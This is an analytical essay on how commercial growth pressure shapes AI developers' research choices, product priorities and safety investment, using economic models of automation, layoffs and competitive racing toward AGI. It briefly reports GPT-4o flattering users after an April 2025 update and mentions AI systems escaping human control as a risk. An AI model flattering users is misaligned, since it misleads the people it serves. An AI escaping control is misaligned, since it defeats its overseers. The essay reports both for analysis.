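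Data contractors, which hire people to write training examples and grade models' answers, are smaller and have less protection when a customer leaves. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of one of the largest, Scale AI, for about $14.3 billion. OpenAI and Google cut back their work with Scale because they didn't want a rival's partner to see their plans, and in July Scale laid off about 14% of its employees.

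Groups that test models for dangerous abilities depend on developers too, though not always for money. METR, an American nonprofit, doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, but it needs their permission to examine a model before release.

### Who chooses the research questions?

Relatively few academic papers on AI acknowledge company funding. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) examined the acknowledgements of nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10% of papers thanked a company for funding and 51% thanked a public or nonprofit funder. The company share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9%. These are minimum figures, because authors don't always declare their funding, and the database lacked NeurIPS, the largest AI conference.

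Looser connections are much more common. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier study which found that 59% of papers about the ethics and social effects of AI in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. A financial tie doesn't mean the company influenced the paper, but outsiders would look to these papers for criticism of the companies.

There is some evidence that company involvement narrows research. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reviews studies by Klinger, Frank and others that found AI research concentrating on fewer tasks and methods, especially where companies took part. Other researchers also pay more attention to work that companies fund. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. This may be because companies pick researchers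 who are already successful.

Compute may matter less for scholarly influence than many academics fear. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by studying papers from leading conferences on language processing. But it also cites 2025 work by Hao and colleagues that found a link between researchers' GPUs and their citations.

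Companies have paid for basic research that helped everyone. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and after they published it in 2017, competitors built products on it. But a company that expects to sell a discovery has a good reason to keep it secret. Stanford HAI found that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. The number of company papers among the year's 100 most-cited AI papers also fell, from 17 in 2021 to six in 2024. Companies built nearly all the leading models in the same period, so it is more likely that they are publishing less of what they know than that they are losing influence over research.

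MIT Sloan quotes Neil Thompson, who has studied companies' growing role in AI research, as saying that academics are getting "priced out", and warns that research in the public interest may suffer where it isn't profitable. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, advise universities to concentrate on judging and checking what companies produce rather than compete at the frontier. Universities have the independence to do this, and public funders could pay for it. Academics can do much of the work with models they can download, but secrecy limits which questions they can study, even when no company pays them. To find out how a closed frontier model learned a dangerous skill, for example, they need its training data and code, which only the company that sells the model can give them.

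## What kinds of AI does growth pressure favour?

Companies build most of the leading AI models, and they choose what to build partly based on what they expect to sell. In the economic theory of directed technical change, inventors work on whatever they expect to earn the most from, so research goes where expected sales are largest, even if a different invention would do more good. In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), the economist Daron Acemoglu compares antibiotics with dietary supplements. In the 2010s Americans spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics and more than $30 billion on supplements, though there is little good evidence that supplements work.

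### Why research follows sales

In Acemoglu's model, scientists choose which of two technologies to work on. The technologies do similar jobs, such as clean and dirty energy. A scientist who invents a machine has a monopoly on it, so scientists compare how much profit a new machine would earn in each technology. Profits are higher when there are more customers and a larger markup, the gap between the price and the cost of production. Earlier inventions can also make later ones of the same kind easier, in which case a technology's early lead tends to widen.

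This comparison leaves out externalities, so scientists work too much on technologies that pollute. It also draws them towards products with high markups. Acemoglu's example is the melanoma drug Yervoy, which went on sale at $120,000 a course and extends life by about four months. Preventing disease may do more good, but preventive treatments appear to have lower markups.

Acemoglu thinks companies and scientists are better at experimenting than governments, so he doesn't want governments to choose inventions. He argues a government could measure externalities and markups and correct for them without guessing which technology will succeed. His estimates suggest large distortions in factory automation, medicine and car engines. None of the estimates concern AI developers, so applying the theory to AI means assuming the same forces operate there.

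Acemoglu also suspects that the market produces too much automation, meaning technology that takes over people's tasks, and too few tools that make people better at them. One reason is that a worker's wage can be higher than the value of what they would otherwise produce. Suppose an employer pays a clerk $30 an hour, and in the next best job the clerk would produce only $20 of work an hour. A machine that does the clerk's job for $25 an hour saves the employer $5. But the economy uses $25 of resources to free labour worth $20, so it is $5 an hour worse off.

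Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argued in 2020 that companies may invest too much in "so-so" automation, which displaces workers without raising productivity much. They also blamed the ambitions of AI researchers, many of whom most admire algorithms that match people at a task. That aim goes back to Alan Turing, and it leads more naturally to replacing people than to helping them. However, new kinds of work have largely made up for the jobs that machines took in the past, an effect Acemoglu and Restrepo include in their models.

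### Two projects

A developer may not choose the project that would do the most good. Suppose it can afford only one of two projects. One is an agent, an AI system that carries out a whole task by itself, for processing insurance claims. Insurers now pay 10,000 clerks $50,000 a year each to do this work, or $500 million in total. The developer would charge insurers $300 million a year for the agent and spend $100 million running it, for a profit of $200 million. If the clerks find other work worth $40,000 a year each, the economy gains $400 million of labour, or $300 million a year after subtracting what it costs to run the agent.

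The other project is a system that detects disease outbreaks early in poor countries. It also costs $100 million a year to run, and it prevents illness that would have cost $2 billion. But the people it protects never find out they would have fallen ill, and most couldn't pay anyway. Health ministries offer $40 million, so the developer would lose $60 million a year on the project, even though it is worth more than six times as much to the world as the claims agent.

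Any company that needs a profit will choose the claims agent, even without pressure to grow. Growth pressure matters when a developer chooses between profitable projects. Suppose software for air traffic controllers would earn $220 million a year indefinitely but could not grow, because there are no more airports to sell it to. At a 10% discount rate, it is worth $2.2 billion. If the claims agent's $200 million can grow by 5% a year as banks and government offices adopt it, it is worth $4 billion by the formula D/(r − g). A developer that needs to keep its share price up will build the claims agent, even though the other product earns more now.

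Large compute commitments also make small markets less worth pursuing. Anthropic needs revenue of roughly $240 billion a year by the end of 2030 to keep its compute commitments at their recent share of revenue. A product with a worldwide market of $2 billion would supply less than 1% of that, even if Anthropic won every customer. A developer with other income has more freedom to do work that earns little. Google DeepMind, for example, has given away its predictions of protein structures since 2021.

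### Why a $30 trillion market includes wages

In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market was more than $30 trillion. A total addressable market is the yearly revenue a company would have if it won every possible customer. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’* that Anthropic's figure is about a quarter of the world's annual economic output. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had claimed $28.5 trillion in its share filing in May, including $26.5 trillion for AI.

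Existing technology budgets are far too small to reach such sums. The 191 technology companies in a broad index of American shares had revenue of $2.4 trillion in 2025, according to Dina (2026), in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*. The research firms Gartner and IDC expect businesses worldwide to spend between $1.1 trillion and $1.4 trillion on software in 2030. To reach $30 trillion, a company has to count what employers now pay people. The *Journal*'s sources said Anthropic did this by starting from all the work that AI models could complete. Workers receive roughly half of the world's income, so $30 trillion is about half of all pay worldwide.

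SpaceX arrived at its number differently. It attributes $22.7 trillion to business applications, a figure that Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM* traces to an estimate of the entire digital economy by the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body. That estimate covers online shops, banks, telephone companies and many other businesses. Their output consists largely of wages and profits, so the total includes a great deal of pay, but SpaceX didn't work out which jobs its AI could do.

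Neither number is a forecast of sales. If an AI system does a clerk's job for a tenth of the clerk's pay, the developer earns only that tenth, and competition from cheap open-weight models could push the price lower still. Alex Brunicki, an investor whom Nolan interviewed, expects professional investors to ignore the $30 trillion figure and build their own forecasts, while small investors may take it literally. In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), Damodaran calls a $22 trillion market for AI "fiction".

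The share price is better evidence of what investors expect, because they have paid it. Damodaran calculates that a value of $2 trillion would require Anthropic to reach revenue of nearly $1.2 trillion in ten years, even if it kept 30% of revenue as profit after tax. By the same ratio, its share price in early December would require about $1.3 trillion, which is as much as Gartner and IDC expect all businesses to spend on software in 2030. Some of that revenue could come from products that don't exist yet, but the most obvious source for the rest is the money businesses now spend on wages. Damodaran notes that the scenarios with the largest market for AI also have the most job losses, many of them in well-paid work.

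### Coding tools and business agents

So far, AI developers have earned the most from programming. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold in the year to mid-2026, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes to the company's coding tool, Claude Code, and to Claude Cowork, which does other office work. Evans (2026) reported in June that technology companies were paying Anthropic $3–4 billion a month and that some companies would pay hundreds of thousands of dollars per programmer.

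Programmers can often tell quickly whether code works, so an AI company that sells coding tools has good reason to make them reliable. It also has reason to make them work for longer without supervision, because the customer has to pay the supervisor. *The AI Layoff Trap* cites a 2025 study by Bastani and Cachon that found that getting people to check AI properly becomes extremely expensive as the AI makes fewer mistakes. Customers may therefore stop checking carefully before the tool is safe to use unsupervised.

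Evans's figures complicate the argument that developers earn most by replacing people. A company that pays hundreds of thousands of dollars per programmer for a tool still employs the programmers, and may spend more on the tool than on their salaries. An assistant can therefore be worth more than a replacement, because an employer won't pay more than a worker's wage to replace them, but may pay more than that for a tool if the extra work it makes possible is valuable enough.

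The same AI tool can assist some workers and replace others. Goldman Sachs and Infosys use a coding agent called Devin, which lets one senior engineer do the work of a five-person team, according to *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026). Devin assists that engineer, but whether it replaces the other four depends on whether the company wants five times as much software.

Markups give developers a reason to build AI for expensive work. Damodaran distinguishes a mass market for basic AI, where standard products compete on cost, from a premium market for difficult tasks and for replacing highly paid labour, where developers can charge more. If Acemoglu's theory applies, developers will concentrate their research on the premium market and give more attention to a tool that helps a corporate lawyer than to one that helps a care worker, even if the care worker's clients need the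 help more.

### Consumer chatbots

Most chatbot users pay nothing. Grok, xAI's chatbot, had about 117 million monthly users in March 2026, of whom an estimated 2–5 million paid, according to Cape Fear Advisors. SpaceX tells investors that consumer subscriptions could bring in $760 billion a year, which would require almost everyone over the age of ten outside China and Russia to pay about $12 a month. Analysts expect the subscription market to reach only $40–75 billion in 2030. Digital advertising was already worth about $600 billion in 2025, so a developer with many non-paying users has good reason to sell advertisements.

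How users pay affects whether a developer profits from longer use. Suppose an hour of conversation costs 10 cents to serve. Two subscribers pay $20 a month each, and one talks for 10 hours while the other talks for 30. The first costs the developer $1 and the second $3, so it earns more from the one who talks less, as long as both renew. If the chatbot is instead free and shows advertisements worth 30 cents an hour, the developer earns $2 from the first user and $6 from the second after serving costs, so it gains by keeping people talking.

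When advertising funds a chatbot, a pleasant ten-minute conversation is worth more to the developer than an answer that solves the problem in one minute. The developer may also be tempted to make the chatbot flatter people, as OpenAI's GPT-4o did after an update in April 2025. But OpenAI was not yet selling advertisements in ChatGPT, and a subscription business also wants to please customers so that they renew. Advertising can also reward saving people's time. Google's search engine became successful partly by sending people quickly to other websites, because they came back with their next question.

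### AI that speeds up AI research

A developer can profit from AI that does AI research even without selling that AI to anyone. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026. If its models found ways to get the same results with 20% less spending, it would save $1.9 billion in six months, which it could spend on improving the next model. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, using AI this way is the core of Anthropic's business plan.

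Automating AI research takes many of the skills that customers already pay for, especially writing code and running long tasks without help. Sales of coding tools therefore help fund this automation, even at a developer that never set out to automate research. In Acemoglu's model, this is the case where earlier advances make later ones of the same kind easier. The developer would keep much of the gain from faster progress, but other people would share the harm if models improved faster than anyone could test them.

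### What companies gain from using AI

Companies that adopt AI are also under pressure to grow, but few have gained much from it so far. A quarter of American businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, a share that had not risen. McKinsey and the Census Bureau surveyed different groups of companies, so their percentages can't be combined.

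A company that adopts AI can use it to cut costs or to sell more. Cutting costs works faster. For example, a company with revenue of $100 million and costs of $90 million, including $50 million in wages, makes a profit of $10 million. If it replaces a fifth of its workers with AI that costs 30% as much, it saves $7 million and its profit rises by 70% to $17 million, which will please investors who wanted growth. The next year, however, profit stays at $17 million unless the company cuts more jobs or finds more customers.

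Some large companies have chosen to cut jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Salesforce, which replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI agents, and the payments company Block, which dismissed nearly half of its 10,000 employees in February 2026. Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of their jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Companies may overstate AI's role in layoffs, because shareholders would rather hear that AI has made workers unnecessary than that sales are weak or managers hired too many people.

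### The layoff trap

Workers are also customers, so if enough companies dismiss them, sales may fall. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, companies automate too much even though they foresee this.

In a simple example, ten identical firms pay each worker $100,000 a year. AI can do any of the jobs for $30,000, a saving of $70,000, but the extra cost of handing a job over to AI rises steadily from nothing for the first job to $100,000 for the last. Workers who lose their jobs recover 30% of their pay from new work or benefits, and all workers spend half their income on the ten firms' products. Each lost job therefore reduces the firms' combined sales by 0.5 × 0.7 × $100,000 = $35,000 a year.

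Each job a firm automates saves it $70,000 and reduces the ten firms' combined sales by $35,000, but the firm bears only a tenth of that loss, or $3,500. It therefore keeps automating until the next job would cost more than $66,500 to automate, which happens once it has automated 66.5% of its jobs. If the ten firms could decide together, they would count the full $35,000 loss and stop at 35%.

In general, let s be the saving per job, ℓ the sales lost per job, N the number of firms, and k the extra cost of handing over the last job. The share of jobs that a firm automates by itself, and the share the firms would choose together, are

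alone: (s − ℓ/N)/k  together: (s − ℓ)/k

and the difference between them is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. A monopolist loses all the sales itself, so it doesn't automate too much. The difference grows as the number of competitors rises, which is the opposite of what economists usually expect from competition.

The firms' owners lose out as well as the workers. In the ten-firm example, automating 66.5% of jobs raises each firm's profit by about $1,200 for every job it started with, whereas stopping at 35% would have raised it by $6,100. But if nine firms stopped at 35% and the tenth didn't, the tenth would gain $11,100. Each firm does better by automating more, whatever the others do, so a voluntary agreement wouldn't last. In the model, more capable AI widens the gap, because each firm also hopes to take market share from its rivals, and these gains cancel out when they all try.

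The size of the effect depends heavily on how much workers spend on their own industry's products. Bank employees, for example, don't spend half their pay at banks. If the figure is 5% instead of 50%, the ten firms automate 69.7% of jobs when they decide alone and 66.5% when they decide together, a gap too small to call a trap. A figure of 50% is easier to believe if the ten firms stand for the whole economy, but then their owners' spending also matters, and the basic model leaves it out. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add it in an extension and find that a gap remains.

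In the basic model, firms produce as much after automating as before, so prices fall when people spend less. The model measures workers' incomes in money and leaves out what they gain from cheaper goods. It shows how competition could cause too many layoffs, but it is not evidence that this has happened.

### Growth through new products

There is also evidence that companies have used AI to expand. Babina, Fedyk, He and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, used workers' CVs and job advertisements to identify the American companies that hired the most AI specialists during the 2010s. Those companies grew faster than others in both sales and employment. They also registered more trademarks and product patents, which suggests that they grew mainly by selling new products rather than by cutting costs. Most of the growth went to companies that were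 already large.

AI in the 2010s mostly made predictions, such as which customers would repay a loan, and could do few jobs from start to finish. Research covering more recent years is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) found that companies needed fewer people for the tasks AI could do, but that companies using AI also grew and hired for other work, which offset most of the loss. One company's growth can shrink another, so this finding doesn't settle what happens to employment overall.

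Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found from American payroll records that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. The decline was in occupations where people mainly used AI to automate tasks, with no similar decline where they mainly used it to help with their work.

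### Replacing workers or helping them?

Growth pressure pushes developers strongly towards building AI for work that somebody already pays for, but only moderately towards replacing the people who do that work. If a coding tool doubles each programmer's output, a customer that keeps all its programmers uses the tool about twice as much as one that dismisses half of them. A developer that charges by use therefore earns more from the customer that keeps its programmers and writes more software.

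AI that replaces employees is easier to sell in one respect, because the developer's sales staff can compare its price with a salary the customer already pays, while the benefit of AI that helps employees is harder to measure. This probably matters most when the customer's investors want results within the year.

Once a firm adopts an AI agent, whether the agent replaces workers depends largely on whether the firm can sell more when its work becomes cheaper. A software company often can, because its customers want features that it never had time to build. An insurer doesn't receive more claims when it processes them faster, so an agent that triples each clerk's output leaves two-thirds of the clerks with nothing to do, even if the developer designed it to help them.

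## In theory, does growth pressure reduce safety investment?

Growth pressure can affect how carefully a developer builds its products as well as which products it builds. It makes delay costly, so the developer has a reason to spend less on safety. But a firm that has grown has more to lose from an accident, which is a reason to spend more. Rivals complicate both effects, so this section starts with a firm that has none.

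### One firm with no rivals

Suppose a developer can make a serious accident less likely by spending money on safety. If it spends s billion dollars, the chance of an accident is

0.1 × e^(−0.5s)

With no spending, the chance is 10%. The first billion lowers it to 6.1% and the second to 3.7%, and each further billion removes 39% of the remaining risk.

An accident would do $1,000 billion of harm, of which the firm would bear $100 billion through lawsuits, lost customers and a lower share price. The firm wants its safety spending and its expected loss to add up to as little as possible, so it minimises

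s + 100 × 0.1 × e^(−0.5s)

The firm gains from spending another dollar on safety as long as that dollar lowers its expected loss by more than a dollar. The reduction per dollar is 5e^(−0.5s), which falls to 1 when s = 2 ln 5, so the firm spends about $3.2 billion and the chance of an accident is 2%. If the firm bore the full $1,000 billion loss, it would spend 2 ln 50, or about $7.8 billion, and the chance would be 0.2%. The $4.6 billion difference is due to the externality alone, because the example does not yet include growth.

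Now suppose that each dollar spent on safety also delays growth worth a dollar to the firm, because the same engineers and chips would otherwise have worked on the next product. Safety then costs the firm twice as much. The firm stops spending at $1.8 billion, where 5e^(−0.5s) = 2, and the chance of an accident doubles to 4%.

Growth may instead double the firm's value, and with it the amount an accident could destroy. With $200 billion at stake, each extra dollar spent on safety lowers the expected loss by 10e^(−0.5s) dollars. The firm therefore spends $4.6 billion, which cuts the chance of an accident to 1%. If safety also becomes twice as expensive, the two changes cancel and the firm goes back to spending $3.2 billion.

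In general, let L be what the firm can lose, in billions of dollars, and c the full cost to the firm of a dollar of safety, including lost growth. The firm stops where 0.05L × e^(−0.5s) = c, so

s = 2 ln(0.05L/c)

and the chance of an accident is 2c/L. Growth pressure reduces safety spending if it raises c by a larger percentage than L, and increases it if L rises by more. Another formula for the chance of an accident would give different amounts, but as long as each extra dollar of safety achieves less than the one before, the direction would still depend on which effect is larger.

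The two effects tend to affect different companies. Past growth raises L, while a need for more growth raises c, most of all for a developer that might miss a loan payment. In the example, a firm with $100 billion at stake spends nothing on safety once c reaches 5. A firm close to failure also has less to lose from an accident. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of going bankrupt even without an accident, its effective stake is $50 billion, and it spends $1.8 billion on safety even if safety work causes no delay.

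Higher safety spending doesn't necessarily make outsiders safer. Suppose that when the firm doubles in size, the total harm from an accident also doubles, from $1,000 billion to $2,000 billion, and the firm would bear a tenth of it in both cases. The firm spends more on safety, and the chance of an accident halves from 2% to 1%. Outsiders' expected loss is still $18 billion, because it was 2% of $900 billion and is now 1% of $1,800 billion.

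Some safety work could pay for itself because customers want reliable products. However, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition encourages safety work on many kinds of accident but leaves catastrophic risks neglected.

### When should a lone firm release?

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, analyse a firm that can either release an AI product now or test it for one period and release it in the next. The product is unsafe with probability λ. A safe product earns a profit of 1 in each period. An unsafe one causes a disaster as soon as the firm releases it, which costs the firm L, and the firm then withdraws it. Testing never raises a false alarm, and it catches an unsafe product with probability β. If both periods count equally, the firm's expected profits are

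release now: 2(1 − λ) − λL

test first: (1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L

Suppose a safe product earns $1 billion in each of two periods, an unsafe one costs the firm $5 billion, and the chance that the product is unsafe is 20%. Releasing it now is worth 2 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 5 = $0.6 billion. Waiting one period to test it is worth $0.8 billion if the test is perfect, so the firm waits. If the test catches only 80% of unsafe products, waiting is worth $0.6 billion, the same as releasing now.

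A poor test makes waiting less attractive because the firm learns more by releasing the product. In the model, one period on the market reveals for certain whether the product is safe. If periods are weighted equally and β is below one half, the firm never tests, and either releases the product immediately or abandons it.

A lone firm can release too late as well as too early, because it ignores some of the benefits to other people as well as some of the harm. Suppose customers gain C for every 1 the firm earns, and a disaster does total harm of D. The expected value to society of each choice is the same as the firm's, except that 1 + C replaces the profit of 1 and D replaces L. Dividing both expressions by 1 + C doesn't change which is larger, and it turns them back into the firm's own expressions with D/(1 + C) in place of L. The firm therefore chooses what is best for society if its liability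 is

L = D/(1 + C)

If a disaster would do $1,000 billion of harm and customers gain $3 for every dollar of profit, the right liability is $250 billion. A firm that had to pay the full $1,000 billion would hold back some products whose benefits justified the risk. In the earlier example, it was right for the firm to bear all the harm only because its safety spending cost customers nothing. The condition is hard to apply because a court would have to estimate C, and because a firm can't pay more than it is worth.

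Developers can also release a model in stages. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that helps both attackers and defenders of computer systems. If the developer gives it to defenders first, they can repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. The best head start balances this benefit against what the developer loses by delaying general release. A developer under more pressure to grow loses more by waiting, so it would choose a shorter head start. Landolt and colleagues object that existing safety frameworks cover whether to release a model but not when.

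### Racing a rival, or waiting for one

Much of the theory about rivals goes back to an Oxford report, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can move faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, more teams and more hostility between them can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Less obviously, the danger also rises when teams know more about each other. One possible reason is that a team that learns it is slightly behind also learns how little safety it would have to give up to take the lead.

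Choi and colleagues add a second firm to their model of the release decision. Firms that release at the same time split the market equally. If only one releases early and its product turns out to be safe, it keeps more than half the market after the other enters. The two products may also share flaws, since developers use similar methods.

To see what a rival changes, keep the earlier figures and the perfect test, and suppose that both products are safe with probability 72% and only one is safe with probability 16%. Each firm's expected profit, in millions of dollars, then depends on how much of the market an early firm keeps:

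| Early firm's later share | Releases early alone | Waits while rival releases | Both release early | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 456 | 224 | 340 | 440 |
| 70% | 384 | 296 | 340 | 440 |
| 60% | 312 | 368 | 340 | 440 |

At 80%, each firm does better by releasing early, whatever the other does. So both release untested products and earn $100 million less than if both had waited. This race to the bottom happens even though each firm would have waited if it had been alone.

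At 70%, each firm waits if it expects its rival to wait, but releases if it expects its rival to release, because releasing then earns it $340 million and waiting earns $296 million. Two firms that want to wait can still end up racing because neither trusts the other to wait. Choi and colleagues call this bad outcome a race driven by "fear of missing out". At 60%, the advantage is too small to matter, and both wait.

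Firms are more likely to race when their products are similar. If one firm's product is safe, the other's probably is too, so the firms are more likely to compete later, and a head start is worth more.

But similarity can also make firms hold back, because a rival's release can reveal whether a firm's own product is safe. Suppose two products have identical flaws and a 22% chance of being unsafe, tests catch 80% of unsafe products, and an early firm keeps 60% of the market. A firm that releases alone expects to earn $148 million, while a rival that waits to see what happens expects $312 million. If both wait, each expects $192 million. Neither wants to go first, although each would expect $230 million if they released together.

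This reluctance costs the firms money, but it may protect everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that if a disaster would do enough harm to society and the two periods count equally, society does best when neither firm releases early. A race to the bottom then hurts the public as well as the firms.

In the model, firms choose when to release but not how much to spend on safety, so it can't show whether competition reduces safety budgets. It also assumes that a firm can withdraw a dangerous product before it does more harm. That may be true of a faulty chatbot, but it is much less plausible for an AI system that has escaped human control or that criminals have copied.

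### More firms and less safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms competing to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely but delays AGI. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, they devote more to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster.

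A simpler race shows why. Each of N firms has 100 engineers and puts x of them on speed and the rest on safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all the engineers working on speed. If it wins, the chance of a disaster is x%. Each firm maximises its chance of winning safely, and when all of them do so,

x = 100 × (N − 1)/(2N − 1)

When two firms compete, each puts 33 engineers on speed. With three firms, each puts 40, and with ten, each puts 47. A firm with more rivals has a smaller chance of winning, and an extra engineer on speed raises that chance by a larger percentage. A firm with no rivals puts nearly everyone on safety, because it has no reason to hurry in this example.

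Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms race for a prize of negative expected value. Market size here seems to mean the number of competing firms rather than the value of their sales, judging by an account from UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the paper's three authors work. Suppose the winner would gain $100 billion if all went well, but there is a 70% chance of a disaster that would cost every firm $50 billion. Winning is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −$5 billion on average. Losing is worth −0.7 × 50 = −$35 billion, because the disaster hurts the losers too. A firm that is sure its rivals will race therefore prefers to race as well, even though every firm would be better off if none did.

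The critical size also determines whether richer firms are safer. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. According to UChicago Harris, they may also improve safety when there are few competitors, because each firm then has enough to invest in both speed and safety. Above the critical size, their effect on risk reverses. This gives some theoretical support to the idea that growth funds safety, but only in a market with few competitors.

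Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the threat of a disaster, however large, would not deter firms from racing if all the competitors would suffer equally whoever caused it. In the last example, raising the cost of a disaster from $50 billion to $500 billion makes winning worth −$320 billion and losing worth −$350 billion. Winning is still better by $30 billion because the disaster lowers both values by the same amount.

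Tan's conclusion assumes that the firm cannot change the risk. If dropping out lowered the chance of a $500 billion disaster from 70% to 63%, the firm's expected loss from staying out would be $315 billion, and it would leave the race even if it was certain to win. One of three frontier developers probably has some influence on the risk, so the conclusion fits a small competitor among many better than it fits a market leader.

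### A race of 18 months or 69

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the difference between racing and coordinating. The race starts with the first model that can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends with the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each spend a fixed 5% of their compute on safety research and choose how to split the rest between capability research and serving customers.

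A catastrophe at any of the three developers ruins them all. If there is none, each ends up with a business, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much as its business. A developer that arrives a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three arrive together. Slower progress gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but developers also spend longer at each dangerous level.

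In Gan's model, three racing developers spend half their compute on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that sets the same research share for all three lengthens this to 69 months and lowers the chance to 6%. Gan chooses the rule that is best for the developers and ignores everyone else's losses, so a rule that protected the public could slow development further.

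Compute doubles every six months in the model, so a developer that halves its research share from 50% to 25% arrives only four months later. The rule therefore has to cut the research share almost to zero.

Gan separates two reasons for racing. One is the contest for the prize. The other is the shared hazard, since each developer counts only the harm to itself from the risk it creates. A month's delay costs a developer 0.25% of the value at stake because the money arrives later, and 2.5% because its chance of the prize falls. If it delays alone, only its own model becomes safer, which gives a third of the reduction in risk that the industry would get if everyone delayed. The developer therefore accepts another month only if a month's delay by everyone would reduce the total hazard by at least

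3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) = 8.25%

Under a common rule, everybody delays together and nobody's chance of the prize changes, so a reduction of 0.25% is enough. Removing only one of the two reasons gives the middle rows of this table, where the 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates:

| Case | Reduction needed to accept a month | Research share | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
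| Racing | 8.25% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| No shared hazard | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| No contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the shared hazard first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 points, which is 91% of the 69-point difference between racing and the common rule. Removing the shared hazard first lowers the chance of catastrophe to 33%, and then removing the contest lowers it by another 27 points, or 39% of the difference. The average of the two shares is 65%.

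The order of removal matters because the effects of the two reasons multiply. The 3 in the calculation comes from the shared hazard and most of the bracket comes from the contest, so removing either one makes the other's effect much smaller. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% when removed first and 20% when removed second. The average is then 44%, so the shared hazard is the larger cause.

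In Gan's model, adding competitors makes developers race harder. Going from two developers to four raises the share of compute they spend on capability research from 11% to 95%, and the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 81%. This agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, although their model divides fixed resources among more firms, while Gan's gives each new developer its own compute.

The two models differ on how competitors respond when one firm slows down by itself. According to UChicago Harris, they should slow down too. In Gan's model, they may slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize. If one of the three developers adopts the common-rule share alone, the others cut their research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%.

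Gan also finds that developers would stop racing if they all published every discovery immediately, because none of them could get ahead. This is compatible with Choi and colleagues' finding that similar products make racing more likely. In their model, firms' products have only their flaws in common, and the first firm to release still gains customers.

### What the race model leaves out

Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on research, then adjusted the strength of the contest until the model produced that share. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but it can't show that commercial prizes make today's developers race. The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5–10%, though not specifically for a race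 at full speed. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest in the model makes developers choose a 50% research share.

The model also leaves out most growth pressure, because the developers' payoffs don't include revenue from customers, even though they spend 45% of their compute serving them. When Gan requires all three developers to spend 25% of their compute on safety, they raise capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. A company with Anthropic's bills could not stop serving customers, so developers that depend on revenue would probably offset less of the required safety spending with more capability research.

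On the other hand, revenue gives developers a reason to build more attractive models, which could speed up research again. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), includes customers and considers whether compute for safety should come from them or from capability research. Taking it from capability research slows progress but lets customers keep their share, while taking it from customers means they lose services during the race. A developer that badly needs revenue has a strong reason not to take compute from customers, and its fear of rivals is a reason not to take it from capability research.

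### Growth without rivals, and with them

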